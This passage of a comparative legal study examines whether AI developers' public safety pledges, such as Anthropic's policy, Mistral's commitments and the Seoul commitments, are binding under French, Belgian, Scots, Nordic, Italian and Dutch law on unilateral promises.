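French courts have been most willing to enforce one-sided promises in employment law. *La responsabilité sociale des entreprises* (Desbarats and Jazottes, 2012) explains that the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, accepted the employer's unilateral undertaking to give legal force to promises that raise legitimate expectations among employees but fit no traditional source of employment law. An employer that announces a yearly bonus may therefore owe it even if no employee or union signed anything. One condition is that the undertaking gives employees an advantage or a guarantee.

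Anthropic's promise to protect staff who report violations of its policy would meet that condition. Suppose a developer's French subsidiary makes the same promise and then dismisses an engineer in Paris for reporting that the company skipped a safety test. She could rely on the promise without showing that she had accepted it, unless the company had already ended it with proper notice. She would have more trouble relying on a promise to keep dangerous models off the market. That promise benefits her only as it benefits everybody else, so a judge would probably not treat it as an advantage of her employment.

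Ethics codes are a harder case. Desbarats and Jazottes report that companies rarely write them into employment contracts, because they would then have to follow the rules on changing such contracts whenever they revised the code. The codes also almost never meet the formal conditions for a collective agreement. Lawyers therefore mostly analyse them as part of the *règlement intérieur*, the internal rules that an employer issues on matters such as discipline and workplace safety.

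Those rules mainly impose duties on the staff, and judges have protected employees from some of them, for instance by striking down provisions that required employees to get permission before using any information they came across at work, including ordinary internal memos. An AI developer's employee in France could cite these decisions against a confidentiality rule that kept her from raising safety concerns, but not to make the company keep its own promises. Desbarats and Jazottes think an ethics code could also bind the company as a unilateral undertaking, but they point to no judgment that has enforced one on that basis.

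### Promising to do what conscience requires

A man in France has no legal duty to support his sister, but if he promises to support her because he believes he ought to, a court may hold him to the promise. French lawyers call his original moral duty a natural obligation, and judges have recognised such obligations between siblings and between unmarried partners. Lawyers used to explain that the duty became enforceable because a new obligation replaced the old one. On 10 October 1995, the Cour de cassation instead based enforceability on the debtor's unilateral undertaking to perform the natural obligation. The Ministère de la justice presents the second paragraph of Article 1100 as codifying the court's case law on natural obligations.

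The rule appeals to claimants because it gives legal weight to a company's moral language. A developer that acknowledges a responsibility to prevent catastrophe, and promises to act on it, seems to have done what the article describes. It could not defend itself merely by calling the duty moral, since every natural obligation starts as a moral duty. But the company itself would have to acknowledge the duty, so President Trump's description of the White House Accord as "morally binding" would not be enough.

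The claimant's main difficulty is that the duty must be owed "towards another". In the family cases, the debtor felt bound in conscience to a particular sister or partner. A developer's duty not to release a dangerous model is owed to the public at large, and it is much less clear that each member of the public could enforce it. Desbarats and Jazottes quote the view that businesses have a moral duty to contribute to the common good, and they link it to the unilateral undertaking. A duty that broad may explain why a company ought to make a safety pledge, but it does not identify anyone to whom the company owes performance.

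The argument would be much stronger for a promise made to a specific recipient. Suppose a developer's testers discover that an unreleased model can break into the patient records of one hospital in Lille. The developer writes to the hospital, acknowledges that exposing its patients' records would be wrong, and promises not to release the model until the hospital has fixed the security flaw. A judge could easily find both a duty of conscience towards the hospital and a promise to perform it.

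According to the ministry, the debtor of a natural obligation may also become bound by beginning to perform it. A claimant might argue that a developer that once held back a dangerous model has begun to perform its duty and must continue. Courts should be slow to accept this, because a cautious company would acquire a legal duty that a careless competitor would not have, and its lawyers would advise it against acting cautiously again.

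### False prizes and the quasi-contract

French courts dealt with misleading prize letters without a special statute like the German one. In one case, a mail-order company had told a Mme Fonvieille, in affirmative and unambiguous terms, that she had won 250,000 francs. The Cour de cassation upheld an order to pay her the money, treating the exchange as an ordinary contract because the company had made a commitment and she had accepted it.

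On 6 September 2002 the court, sitting as a mixed chamber with judges from several of its divisions, chose a different basis. It held that an organiser who tells a named person she has won, without making clear that the prize depends on chance, must deliver the prize. The court classified the announcement as a quasi-contract, a voluntary act that creates a legal obligation without an agreement.

Article 1300 of the reformed code keeps the category of quasi-contracts, which it defines as purely voluntary acts that oblige a person who benefits from them without being entitled to, and sometimes the person who performed them. The code regulates three kinds: managing another person's affairs without authority, receiving a payment that was not due, and unjust enrichment. The drafters did not intend this list to be complete, so the prize rule can still apply.

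A claimant would want the court to extend that rule to safety pledges, because a quasi-contract is a juridical fact and the court need not find that the company intended to be bound. She could argue that a developer which attracts customers with a pledge it intends to ignore behaves much like the sender of a false prize letter. But a safety policy, unlike a prize letter, names no recipient and promises no definite prize that a court could order the company to hand over. Most developers also presumably intend to keep their pledges when they publish them. A judge would be more likely to treat an insincere pledge as misleading advertising than to create a new quasi-contract.

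The French classification differs from the European one. In *Engler*, the Court of Justice treated a claim about a similar letter as contractual when deciding jurisdiction. The Société de législation comparée notes that not every member state shares this interpretation. A French judge can therefore accept jurisdiction under the European rule on contracts and then decide the claim under the French rule on quasi-contracts.

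### A promise the company called "exclusively moral"

The French decision most directly relevant to the word "voluntary" came from a dispute about copied clothes. Créations Nelson, which sold clothes under the brand Comptoir des Cotonniers, had accused its competitor Camaieu of copying its designs. On 19 November 2001 they signed a settlement in which Camaieu International promised not to copy Nelson's products. The settlement described this promise as "exclusively moral" and provided that a breach would not count as a failure to perform the agreement.

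A few weeks later the companies were in dispute again. The Paris Court of Appeal found that one Camaieu product infringed Nelson's rights in a design called "Drap". Another Camaieu product, "Glace", reproduced a design called "Danloux", which was not new or original enough for the law to protect. The court still let Nelson complain about "Glace" on the basis of the promise. It also found that Camaieu had tried to create the impression of a matching range.

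Camaieu appealed, arguing that a court cannot enforce a purely moral commitment. The commercial chamber of the Cour de cassation rejected the appeal in *Chambre commerciale, 23 janvier 2007, n° 05-13.189* (2007). The court held that the clause was legally binding because the company, by promising not to copy the products, even "morally", had expressed an unequivocal and deliberate intention to bind itself to its competitor.

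Mestre and Fages, in *L'article 1134 du code civil et la pesée juridique des mots* (2007), cite the decision as an example of how French judges are determined to draw the border between law and non-law themselves, rather than leave it to the parties. They think the decision goes particularly far, because Camaieu had taken care to call its commitment moral, and they suggest that the particular context probably explains the result. They also compare it with earlier cases in which judges took a similar attitude to commitments of honour.

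The court's reasoning is not entirely satisfying, because the judges did not explain why they enforced Camaieu's promise not to copy but disregarded its equally deliberate statement that it would not be liable under the agreement if it did. The best defence of the result is that the promise formed part of a settlement. Nelson had presumably given something up in exchange, and a promise that Camaieu could break without consequence would have been worth very little to Nelson.

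The decision means that a developer whose pledge is governed by French law cannot rely on a label alone to avoid being bound. The words "exclusively moral" did not protect Camaieu, so the word "voluntary" is unlikely to protect a company whose pledge otherwise reads as an obligation. "Voluntary" is also the weaker label, since it may mean only that the company chose to make the promise.

But Camaieu made its promise to a competitor, Nelson, in a signed agreement that ended a lawsuit between them. Because Nelson had agreed to the clause, the judges did not have to decide whether a promise can bind without acceptance. They found that Camaieu intended to be bound to Nelson in particular. A claimant who has only read a public safety policy has no similar evidence that the developer intended to be bound to her. She can use the decision to challenge the label "voluntary", but she needs another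 argument to show that the developer promised her something.

The decision would help more if a developer had signed an agreement with a particular hospital group in which it promised not to release a certain model but called the promise voluntary. Unlike a pledge to the public, that promise would have a named recipient that had accepted it.

The claimant would still have to sue the right company. Camaieu SA, another company in the group, objected that only Camaieu International had promised not to copy. The court let Nelson's claim against Camaieu SA go ahead because that company had also signed the settlement. A parent company that had signed nothing would have a stronger objection.

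### How much the company promised

A French judge who finds a binding promise must also decide whether the company must achieve the promised result or only make an effort to achieve it. In another decision, of 20 February 2007, the Cour de cassation considered a case in which shareholders had promised to ensure that a company's cash needs were covered *au mieux*, roughly "as well as possible", for a year. The Paris court had understood this as a promise to make reasonable efforts, but the Cour de cassation held that the shareholders had to achieve the result.

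Mestre and Fages place the phrase on a scale that French courts already use for letters of intent. A company that promises to "do what is necessary" must traditionally achieve the result, while one that promises to "do its best" only has to make an effort. This difference could decide a case about a safety pledge. If a developer undertakes to ensure that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, a claimant only has to show that the model can. If it undertakes to do its best to prevent this, the claimant must show that its efforts fell short, and most of the evidence for that is in the company's own files.

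The court gives promises to talk a narrower reading. Mestre and Fages discuss an October 2006 decision on a clause that required the parties to meet if certain events occurred. The decision suggests that such a clause does not oblige the parties to reach a new agreement unless they say so more firmly. By the same reasoning, a developer that promised to consult outside experts before releasing a model would have to consult them but not follow their advice.

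### French and Quebec views on corporate commitments

Desbarats and Jazottes argue that a company takes a legal risk when it voluntarily adopts an ethics code. In addition to the unilateral undertaking, they point out that French courts strongly tend to give contractual force to brochures, catalogues and other advertising, and they see no reason to treat an ethics charter differently. They also quote the view that a judge is not automatically bound by the parties' intention that their agreement have no legal force, which fits the Camaieu decision.

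Desbarats and Jazottes's argument from advertising is the most useful to a paying customer, because a court could add the promise to the customer's existing contract. It does not help someone who bought nothing. They also accept that company charters are unlikely to become an independent source of employment law, so even on their account a code needs an established legal category to give it force.

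Larouer develops this point in *Codes de conduite* (2024) by separating a code's form from its content. In form, a code of conduct is soft law. The company writes it to serve its own interests, and no authority enforces it. But a court can reclassify a particular provision as a unilateral undertaking or as part of the company's internal rules, which gives the provision the legal force of that category. So even if a judge finds that a safety policy as a whole is not binding, a particular promise in it may still be.

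Larouer also notices that in codes for their own group, companies tend to explain what they do, want and promote, as well as what they undertake. In codes for suppliers, they "expect" and "require", and often threaten to end the business relationship. A safety policy mostly concerns the company's own conduct, so a claimant should expect the gentler wording. Larouer finds that codes on digital ethics mainly proclaim broad principles such as trust, security and transparency, which a court would struggle to turn into definite obligations.

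The Quebec scholar Julie Biron and the French scholar Géraldine Goffaux Callebaut are more cautious about direct enforcement. In *La juridicité des engagements socialement responsables des sociétés* (2016), they report that business lawyers often regard corporate codes as public relations. The two scholars think this view underrates the codes, which inform investors, consumers and courts in both Quebec and France, and so help outsiders put pressure on companies. The codes can also acquire legal effect through the rules on evidence and civil liability.

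A claimant should be careful about quoting Biron and Goffaux Callebaut's phrase "real normative force". They adopt the idea that a norm gets its force above all from its addressees' belief that it obliges them. A developer's engineers may follow a safety policy every day because they believe it obliges them, without the company owing a legal duty to anyone outside it.

Their article also reports that 38 of the 40 companies in France's main share index had an ethics code at the time, so enforcing codes generally would affect nearly all of France's largest companies. It is unlikely that so many companies meant to give the public a right to sue over every promise in their codes. A court can decline to enforce codes generally and still enforce the occasional sentence in which a company clearly meant to be bound.

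### Two sentences from Mistral AI, and a third it signed

Mistral AI is the developer most clearly subject to French law, but it had published no safety framework when METR compiled its list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. Unless it has published one since, an adviser has to look for promises elsewhere on the company's website.

Mistral's page on *Child abuse prevention* contains the firmer of the two possible sentences, "Today, Mistral AI commits to implementing preventative and proactive principles". The company applies these principles to how it develops, deploys and maintains its technology. "Commits" is a verb of obligation, the sentence names the company that is to perform, and the page is in the legal section of the website. A reader could reasonably understand this as more than a hope. If a judge agreed, the lack of acceptance would be less of a problem than in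 Germany, because Mistral is based in France.

The pledge's verb is firm, but what the company promised to do is less definite. A company with no safeguards would break the promise, but a claimant would find it hard to show that omitting one safeguard was a breach unless the principles themselves required that safeguard. The duty-of-conscience argument is unusually good here, because hardly anyone would deny a moral duty to protect children from sexual abuse. But Mistral would owe that duty to children in general, so a particular child's family would have to persuade the court that the company had also made its promise to them. The claim is arguable, but the family would be more likely to lose than win.

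In its *Usage Policy*, Mistral writes that "we believe in minimizing the risk of abuse", as one of several principles that guide its services. This sentence does not meet the definition in Article 1100-1, because the company expresses a belief without undertaking to do anything and so shows no will to produce legal effects. The Camaieu decision does not help a claimant, because Camaieu had at least promised to refrain from specific conduct. Even if the principle were binding, the policy does not apply to Mistral's open-source models or to products that run on a customer's own infrastructure, so a claimant who feared misuse of an openly available model could not rely on it.

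By joining the Seoul commitments, Mistral made a much stronger promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its own thresholds. Given the outcome of the Camaieu case, Mistral could not escape this promise in a French court merely by pointing to the word "voluntary". It could, however, argue that if it made the promise to anyone in particular, it was to the British and South Korean governments, which announced the commitments.

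Enforcing the thresholds would also be difficult in practice, because the companies were to set them in their own frameworks. As long as Mistral has published no framework, a court has no threshold against which to measure a model. The promise to publish a framework is specific and has a deadline, the French summit of February 2025. If a French judge ever treated part of the Seoul text as a unilateral undertaking by Mistral, that promise would be the easiest part to enforce, although a claimant would still have to show that Mistral intended to owe the public a legal duty to publish the framework.

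## Whether Belgian law, or another system with a wider rule, makes the pledge binding

Belgian courts have long accepted that a promise can create an obligation by its maker's will alone, even if it offers no reward and performs no duty of conscience. French lawyers are still divided on this question. Since 1 January 2023, Articles 5.125 and 5.126 of the Belgian Civil Code have also provided for such promises. A claimant who can rely on Belgian law therefore does not need an acceptance or a statutory exception, and can argue directly from what the developer wrote and meant.

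Someone seeking to enforce the pledge will seldom be able to rely on Belgian law, though. None of the developers discussed so far is run from Belgium, so the usual rule on governing law leads to another country's law, as it did for the software company in Ghent. Belgian law matters mainly to consumers who live in Belgium and whose contracts contain no valid choice of another law, and to employees who normally work there.

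### From a silent code to an express rule

Belgium long used a civil code inherited from France, which did not list the one-sided promise as a source of obligations. But on 18 December 1974 the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court in civil cases, recognised it as one. The court confirmed this in two judgments of 9 May 1980 and has followed it since. According to de Saint Moulin's *L'engagement unilatéral de volonté à la rescousse des victimes du Softenon*, the academic debate peaked in the early 1980s and then faded.

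Some writers, including Jean Van Ryn, wanted to enforce a one-sided promise only if it belonged to an institution that Belgian law already had. That restriction would have left Belgium close to Germany, which enforces such promises only in a few exceptional cases, but the courts did not adopt it. In 1998 the Ghent Court of Appeal held that a certain and openly expressed will is enough to make such a promise binding. Max-EuP 2012 left Belgium off its short list of systems that recognise the one-sided promise. That omission was doubtful even then and is plainly out of date now.

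Article 5.126 of the new code applies the rules on contracts to one-sided acts, except where an act has rules of its own. The four conditions for a valid contract therefore apply to these acts, as George (2023) explains in *Objet, cause et régime des nullités*. The promisor must consent freely and knowingly and must have legal capacity. The promised performance must be lawful and determinable by a court, and the reason for promising must be lawful. The new articles took effect before any company had published a frontier safety policy, so no such policy is too old for them to apply.

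The parties will mostly argue about whether the developer made its will public, whether the pledge's content is definite enough, and whether the developer intended to be legally bound. Capacity and lawfulness will rarely be in dispute.

*La force obligatoire des codes de conduite* (Denoncin, 2025), a Louvain master's thesis on company codes, describes the one-sided promise as a subsidiary source of obligation, meaning that it creates an obligation only if the promisor does not already owe it on another ground. A subscriber whose contract already contains the pledge would therefore have to sue on the contract. A developer might also argue that a pledge to do what European AI rules require adds nothing, but a subscriber could answer that a duty owed to a regulator is not an obligation owed to her.

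### A will that the company itself has made public

A decision that the company keeps to itself has no effect. If the promise is for particular people, the company must notify them, and it is bound once they have learned of the promise or could reasonably have done so. If the promise is for an indefinite public, publicity is enough, so a developer that puts its safety policy on its website has met the communication requirement.

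The publicity must come from the company or from someone acting for it. This requirement may not be met when several companies adopt a text together and someone else publishes it. Denoncin gives the example of the European code of practice against disinformation, which Meta signed and the European Commission published. Denoncin is not aware that Meta publicised its own adherence, and concludes that a signatory in that position has made no unilateral undertaking.

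Signatories of the Seoul commitments could raise the same objection, because the British and South Korean governments announced the text. A claimant suing a signatory should look for a page where the company itself says it has joined. If she finds none, she has to show that the governments were speaking for the company. It is very unlikely that they listed the company without its agreement, but that agreement would not by itself show that it had authorised them to make a promise to the public in its name.

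### The circulars about bitumen

The leading dispute over a promise's intended audience involved road builders. In 1974, after the price of bitumen rose, Belgium's minister of public works decided to compensate contractors whose tenders dated from before the end of March. He explained this in circulars to the heads of his departments. Contractors later claimed that he had bound the state to compensate them.

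Two courts of appeal disagreed about whether the minister meant the follow-up circular of 2 September 1974 to bind the state to the contractors. In 1978 the Antwerp court held that he did not, partly because he had written to his own heads of department. In 1979 the Brussels court found that he did. The Court of Cassation let both readings stand. In its judgment of 9 May 1980 it accepted that a minister's will alone can bind the administration to a contractor, but did not disturb the Antwerp court's finding that this minister had no such will. In September 1981 it also rejected the state's challenge to the Brussels reading.

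The Court of Cassation's limited role explains these apparently contradictory results. The lower courts decide, as a question of fact, whether someone intended to be bound. The Court of Cassation intervenes only if a judge has given a document a meaning that its words cannot support, and the circular's words could support either reading.

Winning a case about a safety pledge in one Belgian court would therefore give little protection against losing in another, even over the same sentence. Some developers could also argue that their pledges are internal instructions, as the circular was an instruction to officials. OpenAI's rule that a model "is not deployed" while its risks are too high, for example, reads like an instruction to its own staff. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI published the rule. It would fit a leaked internal manual much better, and a claimant could not base a claim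 of unilateral undertaking on such a manual.

### Content that a court can determine

On 23 January 2019 the French-speaking court of first instance in Brussels held that a promise of a subsidy is binding if it is precise enough to stand on its own, for example because it fixes the amount and the purpose. In March 2016 Joëlle Milquet, then culture minister of Belgium's French Community, had confirmed by email that the Community would support a theatre's project with 200,000 euros. She resigned a month later, and in December the government granted only 50,000. The email fixed both the amount and the purpose, and the court ordered the Community to carry out the promise for the remaining 150,000 euros.

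Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months would pass this test. It resembles an example in Denoncin's thesis, Belgian energy suppliers' promise to tell each customer once a year which tariff would be cheapest for her. A promise not to release a model above a threshold also passes if the company has set the threshold and described how it measures models against it. A promise to delay development "as needed" gives a judge much less guidance.

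Companies often make written commitments without making their extent clear. Denoncin cites a TotalEnergies charter in which the company "sees to" controlling its energy use, emissions and waste. He regards this as a commitment whose extent is hard to determine. On that view, a developer that promised to "see to" the security of its model weights could not leave them on an unprotected server, but would otherwise have considerable freedom.

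If a doubt remains after the judge has interpreted the promise, the judge resolves it in the promisor's favour. Caroline Cauffman, who wrote her doctoral thesis on one-sided promises, derives this rule from the requirement that the promisor's will must be certain. Denoncin finds the same rule in Article 5.66 of the new code, which Article 5.126 extends to one-sided acts. De Saint Moulin notes that this extension used to be controversial.

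Suppose a developer promises to test every model "before deployment" and then gives twenty business customers a month's trial of an untested model. "Deployment" could mean any use outside the company or only a general release. If neither the policy nor its context settles the point, a Belgian judge should choose the second meaning, under which the developer has kept its promise. The rule does not help a company that proposes a far-fetched meaning for clear words.

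### Did the company mean to owe a legal duty?

Belgian lawyers distinguish a promisor's intention to do what it promises from its intention to be legally bound to do it, and a binding promise requires both. The first is usually obvious from a safety policy, since a company that writes "we commit" wants readers to expect it to act, but the company may not want those readers to be able to sue if it doesn't.

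Opinions differ on whether the claimant must prove the second intention or whether the court may presume it once she has proved a serious promise. One argument for a presumption is that businesses know what commitments are, and that a company which publishes a definite one should have to explain why it did not intend to be legally bound. This argument works well between trading partners but is weaker for statements to the public, because companies publish many of these to reassure people or influence policy and receive nothing specific in return.

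The case law is also hard to reconcile with a presumption. In 1996 the Liège Court of Appeal held that a unilateral undertaking by its nature presupposes an intention to take on an obligation. If that intention is part of what makes the promise binding, the person who relies on the promise should have to prove it. Article 8.5 of the Civil Code requires proof to a reasonable degree of certainty. Some scholars also require a "certain" will, to protect the promisor, but Lucien Simont observed that this requirement belongs to the rules on evidence, and Denoncin agrees that it adds nothing to the ordinary standard.

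The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because a claimant without an admission can ask the judge to infer the intention to be bound from the words and the circumstances. Belgian judges have sometimes inferred it from very little. In 2009, the Mons Court of Appeal held a man to his statement to the police that he would pay for repairs to someone's car as a sign of goodwill, even though he had denied any involvement in the damage. By contrast, the Liège court decided in 2007 that a company had only stated what it intended to do and had not bound itself, partly because it had used the conditional.

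A safety policy is far more deliberate than a remark at a police station. But the man in Mons had offered to pay for the repair of a particular car, so it was clear whom he would owe and roughly how much. A safety policy is seldom that specific about what its maker would owe or to whom.

In 1999 the Antwerp Court of Appeal applied the general rule to a business, ordering a mail-order company to hand over the first prize in a lottery because its letter had clearly told a consumer that he had won it. The court relied on the company's one-sided will and on the consumer's right not to be misled, whereas Germany needed a special statute to reach this result and France used a quasi-contract. The reasoning is useful against a developer that says it never meant its pledge seriously, because the mail-order company presumably never meant to hand over the prize either, and the court judged it by its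 letter.

### The effect of a disclaimer

A developer can prevent most of these arguments with one sentence, such as "This policy creates no legal obligations." The sentence is not automatically decisive, because Belgian judges look for the promisor's real intention and are not tied to the literal words. But it is very strong evidence, because only the promisor's intention creates the duty in a unilateral undertaking.

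The promise in the French judgment against Camaieu was part of a settlement, so the judgment does not show that a public pledge binds a developer despite a disclaimer. Unlike a settlement, a public pledge is not something anyone bargained for, so nobody loses the benefit of a bargain if the disclaimer defeats it.

A claimant could still overcome a disclaimer if the company's conduct contradicted it. Suppose the policy denies any legal effect, but the company's sales staff write to a hospital in Liège, saying that the hospital can hold the company to its promise not to release a dangerous model. The hospital would rely on the letter, which is addressed to it and contains no disclaimer, and use the policy only to show what the company had promised.

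Anthropic's phrase "voluntary framework" is weaker than an express denial, but it still counts against the claimant. In the thalidomide case, the Brussels Court of Appeal stressed that the minister had promised without any reservation, and a judge will notice that Anthropic's pledge differs on this point.

Judges may also use evidence from after the promise to establish what its maker meant, as the Court of Cassation held in 1991. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic measured itself against "the full letter of its requirements", which suggests that it treated the policy as rules rather than hopes. But the review does not suggest that Anthropic thought outsiders could enforce those rules.

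### The promise to the thalidomide victims

One Belgian decision concerns thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960 and that caused severe malformations in their children. The firm Rodolphe Coles distributed it in Belgium from 1959 under the name Softenon. Seventeen people born between February 1960 and December 1962 later sued the Belgian state.

Their main claim, that the state had been negligent, failed. On 22 February 2018, the Brussels Court of Appeal did find that the government should have banned the drug by the end of February 1962, when it was clear that some pharmacists were ignoring the distributor's recall. The drug was not suspended until June. But by the end of February all but one of the claimants had already been born or had been in the womb for months, and the remaining claimant could not prove when her mother had bought the drug.

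Some of the claimants raised a second argument for the first time on appeal. On 22 March 2010, an official press release announced that the government had agreed to set aside 5 million euros for the victims. A foundation, still to be created, would divide the money among them. On 21 April, the health minister, Laurette Onkelinx, confirmed the decision in a letter to the lawyer of some of the victims.

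The letter gave the amount, named the public budget that would fund it, and stated that the foundation would pay each victim a lump sum. It defined the victims as people born in Belgium between 1 January 1958 and 1 April 1963 whose malformations were shown to result from a thalidomide drug that Coles had distributed and their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The minister added that the government had given her this mandate and that she naturally intended to carry it out, starting with the necessary legislation.

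The government fell within days. On 17 May the minister wrote again to explain that a caretaker government could not take new initiatives and that its successor would have to decide. The victims started proceedings in September. On appeal, they asked the court to order the state to create the foundation within three months and give it the 5 million euros with interest, with a penalty of 5,000 euros for each day of delay.

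The court held that the letter was "incontestably" a unilateral undertaking, which the press release had publicly confirmed. The state argued that the minister could not commit the money because only parliament can authorise such spending. The court agreed about parliament, but found that the state had promised to create a foundation and to submit a bill granting it the 5 million euros, neither of which depended on parliament. The state also objected that it could not favour these victims over people with other disabilities. The court rejected this objection and added that the promise required no admission of fault or moral duty, because a wish to support disaster victims was a sufficient reason for it.

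The fall of the government had not ended the promise either, just as it had not ended the state's contracts or treaties. The court therefore ordered the state to present a draft bill for the foundation to the Chamber of Representatives, for inclusion in the next budget law. It refused for now to add the daily penalty, because nothing yet showed that the state would ignore the judgment.

The court held that the promise bound the state to everyone who met the description in the letter, not only to the people who had sued. De Saint Moulin thinks this goes too far. In her view, only the people to whom the minister had addressed the promise could enforce it, while the other victims would benefit once the state had performed it.

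In May 2019 Belgium passed a law granting each surviving victim 125,000 euros, but the government insisted that it was not admitting the judgment was right. It had appealed to the Court of Cassation to stop courts from turning declarations of intent into obligations, according to the new health minister, Maggie De Block. De Saint Moulin wrote while that appeal was pending, so an adviser would need to find out how it ended before citing the judgment. Even if the victims lost, the ruling might not affect private promises, because much of the state's case concerned the powers of ministers and courts. In 2025 Denoncin still described the binding force of one-sided promises as undisputed in Belgium.

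### Had the victims accepted?

In the judgment, the court wrote that the victims had accepted the commitment, and the summary printed with the judgment repeats this. The Brussels court that decided the theatre case likewise called the minister's promise "firm, unconditional and accepted". A developer's lawyer would cite these passages to argue that a pledge must be accepted to be binding, since the judges would otherwise have had little reason to mention acceptance.

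De Saint Moulin considers the remark superfluous and points out that the court identified no facts showing acceptance. The judgment supports her. If acceptance had been essential, the promise could have bound the state only to the victims who had accepted it, yet the court extended it to everyone who fitted the description, including people who may never have heard of the letter. The Mons court had also held in 2009 that a person can bind himself whether or not the beneficiary accepts.

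A careful claimant should still accept the pledge in writing, before the breach if she can. She should also accept it in writing if she means to rely on the European consumer rules.

### From a state to a company

The promisor in the thalidomide case was a state, and it is debatable whether that helps or hurts a claimant suing an AI developer. The doctrine began in private law, and the victims' difficulty was showing that it also applied to public authorities. A company cannot object that only parliament may spend its money or that a judge is interfering with the legislature. In these respects, a claimant suing a developer has an easier case than the victims had.

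The more important difference is between the two promises. After the cabinet had decided the matter, the minister wrote to the lawyer of particular victims and offered a fixed sum to a closed group of people who had suffered a known injury. A developer that publishes a safety policy addresses everybody, about injuries that may never happen. The judgment therefore gives much more support to a claimant who has received something like the minister's letter than to one who has only read a published policy.

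A developer would share De Block's worry about declarations of intent. De Saint Moulin accepts that courts should be slow to find legal commitments in political statements, but thinks the danger is limited because the judge must check in every case that the promisor meant to take on an obligation. Whether a safety pledge is binding will depend mostly on that check, which will usually favour the company.

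### Testing the embedded-evaluator pledge

Anthropic's promise about embedded evaluators is a good test because Amodei himself wrote that the company had "committed" to it. Suppose Belgian law governed the promise. The table compares the promise with the minister's letter and Altman's reply that OpenAI would do the same.

| | The minister's letter | Anthropic's evaluators | Altman's "we will do the same" |
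|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A minister carrying out a cabinet decision | The chief executive, in essays | The chief executive, on X |
| Addressee | The lawyer of some of the victims | The public | The public |
| Content | A foundation, and a bill to give it 5 million euros | Outside evaluators with access like that of employees | Whatever Anthropic had promised |
| Left open | The exact wording of the bill | The limits of the access, which press reports describe differently | Starting date, number of evaluators, way of choosing them |

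Both companies meet the first condition if the two men were speaking for them. If Belgian law also governs the men's authority, it helps the claimant. Since 1988 the Court of Cassation has held a principal to the acts of an apparent representative if the other side legitimately believed he had authority, even if the principal was not at fault. Few readers would doubt that a chief executive can speak for his company about who may enter its offices.

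The core of Anthropic's pledge is definite. Anthropic would have broken it on any reading if no outside evaluator had any access, or if evaluators could see only what the public sees. A court would resolve any remaining doubt about the extent of the access in Anthropic's favour. Altman's reply has too little detail to enforce separately, although a judge could use Anthropic's pledge to fill some of the gaps, since Altman adopted it.

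Both would probably fail on the intention to be legally bound. Amodei made the pledge in an essay urging governments and competitors to slow the pace of AI development, where it shows that Anthropic is willing to go first. A reader would take it as a serious public commitment and expect Anthropic to be criticized for breaking it. It is much less clear that the reader would expect a lawsuit or could tell who would be entitled to bring one. The word "committed" is some evidence of an intention to be legally bound, but not enough to give a judge a reasonable degree of certainty.

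The answer changes if Anthropic writes to a particular organisation, "From 1 January your two evaluators will have the same access as our employees, for two years." That letter has an addressee, a start date, a duration and a standard for measuring the promised access. Under Belgian law it could bind Anthropic as soon as the organisation received it, even without a reply.

### Scotland and the Nordic countries

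Scots law has recognised one-sided promises for centuries. Viscount Stair, whose *Institutions* of 1681 Scottish courts still treat as an authority, wrote that a promise needs no acceptance, and noted that Grotius disagreed. Scots law does not require consideration either, so a pledge that is unenforceable in English law because no one accepted it or gave consideration for it might be binding in Scotland.

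Formalities are unlikely to prevent a pledge from binding its maker. The Requirements of Writing (Scotland) Act 1995 requires a signed document for a gratuitous one-sided obligation, but exempts obligations that someone undertakes in the course of business, which should cover a company's safety policy. Showing that the developer intended to bind itself is harder. In *Regus (Maxim) Ltd v Bank of Scotland plc* (2013), a bank had written to a tenant that it held money for the landlord's share of the cost of fitting out an office. The Scottish appeal judges held that the bank had given information and had not promised to pay. A developer would cite the case to argue that any sentence describing its present practice is not a promise.

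Scots law will also seldom apply. The United Kingdom kept the rules of the Rome I Regulation after it left the European Union, so a Scottish judge would normally apply the law of the place from which the developer is run. For a company run from London, that is English law, with its requirement of consideration.

Nordic contract law is built on the promise rather than on agreement, which is the basis of contract in most of Europe. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland adopted closely related contracts acts between 1915 and 1929, which treat an offer as binding on the person who makes it. Danish and Norwegian lawyers in particular draw from this a general principle that a promise binds once it has reached the person it was made to, whether or not she accepts. A reader of a safety policy would still have to show both that the developer had made a promise and that the promise was made to her.

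Swedish law is more cautious about enforcing promises of gifts, but it has an exception relevant to public pledges. Under a 1936 statute, an informal promise to give away movable property does not normally bind the donor. It does bind him if he put the promise in a document and handed it over, or if the circumstances show that he meant the promise to become publicly known. The publicity exception makes sense for a businessman who takes public credit for a donation and then does not pay. The statute does not cover a promise to hold back a model, because that is not a gift of property, but a claimant could cite the statute as evidence that publicity is a sign of seriousness in Swedish law. Her opponent would reply that the legislature limited the rule to gifts.

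### Italy and the Netherlands

Italian law states the restrictive rule more explicitly than German law does. Under Article 1987 of the Italian Civil Code, a one-sided promise creates an obligation only in the cases that the law allows. One of those cases, set out in Article 1989, is wider than the German promise of reward. It covers a public promise of a performance to anyone who is in a certain situation or does a certain act, and it binds the promisor as soon as the promise is public.

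The words "in a certain situation" mean that the claimant need not have done anything. If a developer publicly promised to pay to restore any hospital records that attackers had damaged using its model, an Italian hospital with such damage could claim the money. If the promise had no time limit, it would normally lapse unless someone told the developer within a year that such damage had occurred.

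A pledge not to release a dangerous model fits the article less well. An Italian judge would probably reject the argument that everyone exposed to a cyberattack is "in a certain situation" and that the developer's restraint is a performance in their favour. That description would cover almost the whole population, and the article requires the beneficiaries to be distinguishable from the public at large.

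Italian law makes a pledge binding more readily if the developer addresses it to a particular recipient. Under Article 1333, an offer that burdens only the person who makes it is irrevocable once it reaches the addressee, and it becomes a contract if the addressee does not refuse it within the time that custom or the nature of the matter allows. A hospital in Milan that received such a promise in writing would therefore have a contract even if it never replied.

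The Dutch code helps a claimant least of these four. Obligations arise only where the law provides for them, and a contract requires an offer and an acceptance. Like the Italian code, it sometimes treats silence as consent. Under Article 7:175, an offer of a gift to a particular person counts as accepted if that person learns of it and does not promptly refuse. The rule does not cover offers to the public at large, and a company that keeps a model off the market has not made anyone a gift in the article's sense. A Dutch court would therefore reach much the same result as a German one, and look for an offer in the policy and some conduct that accepted it.

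### The European model rules

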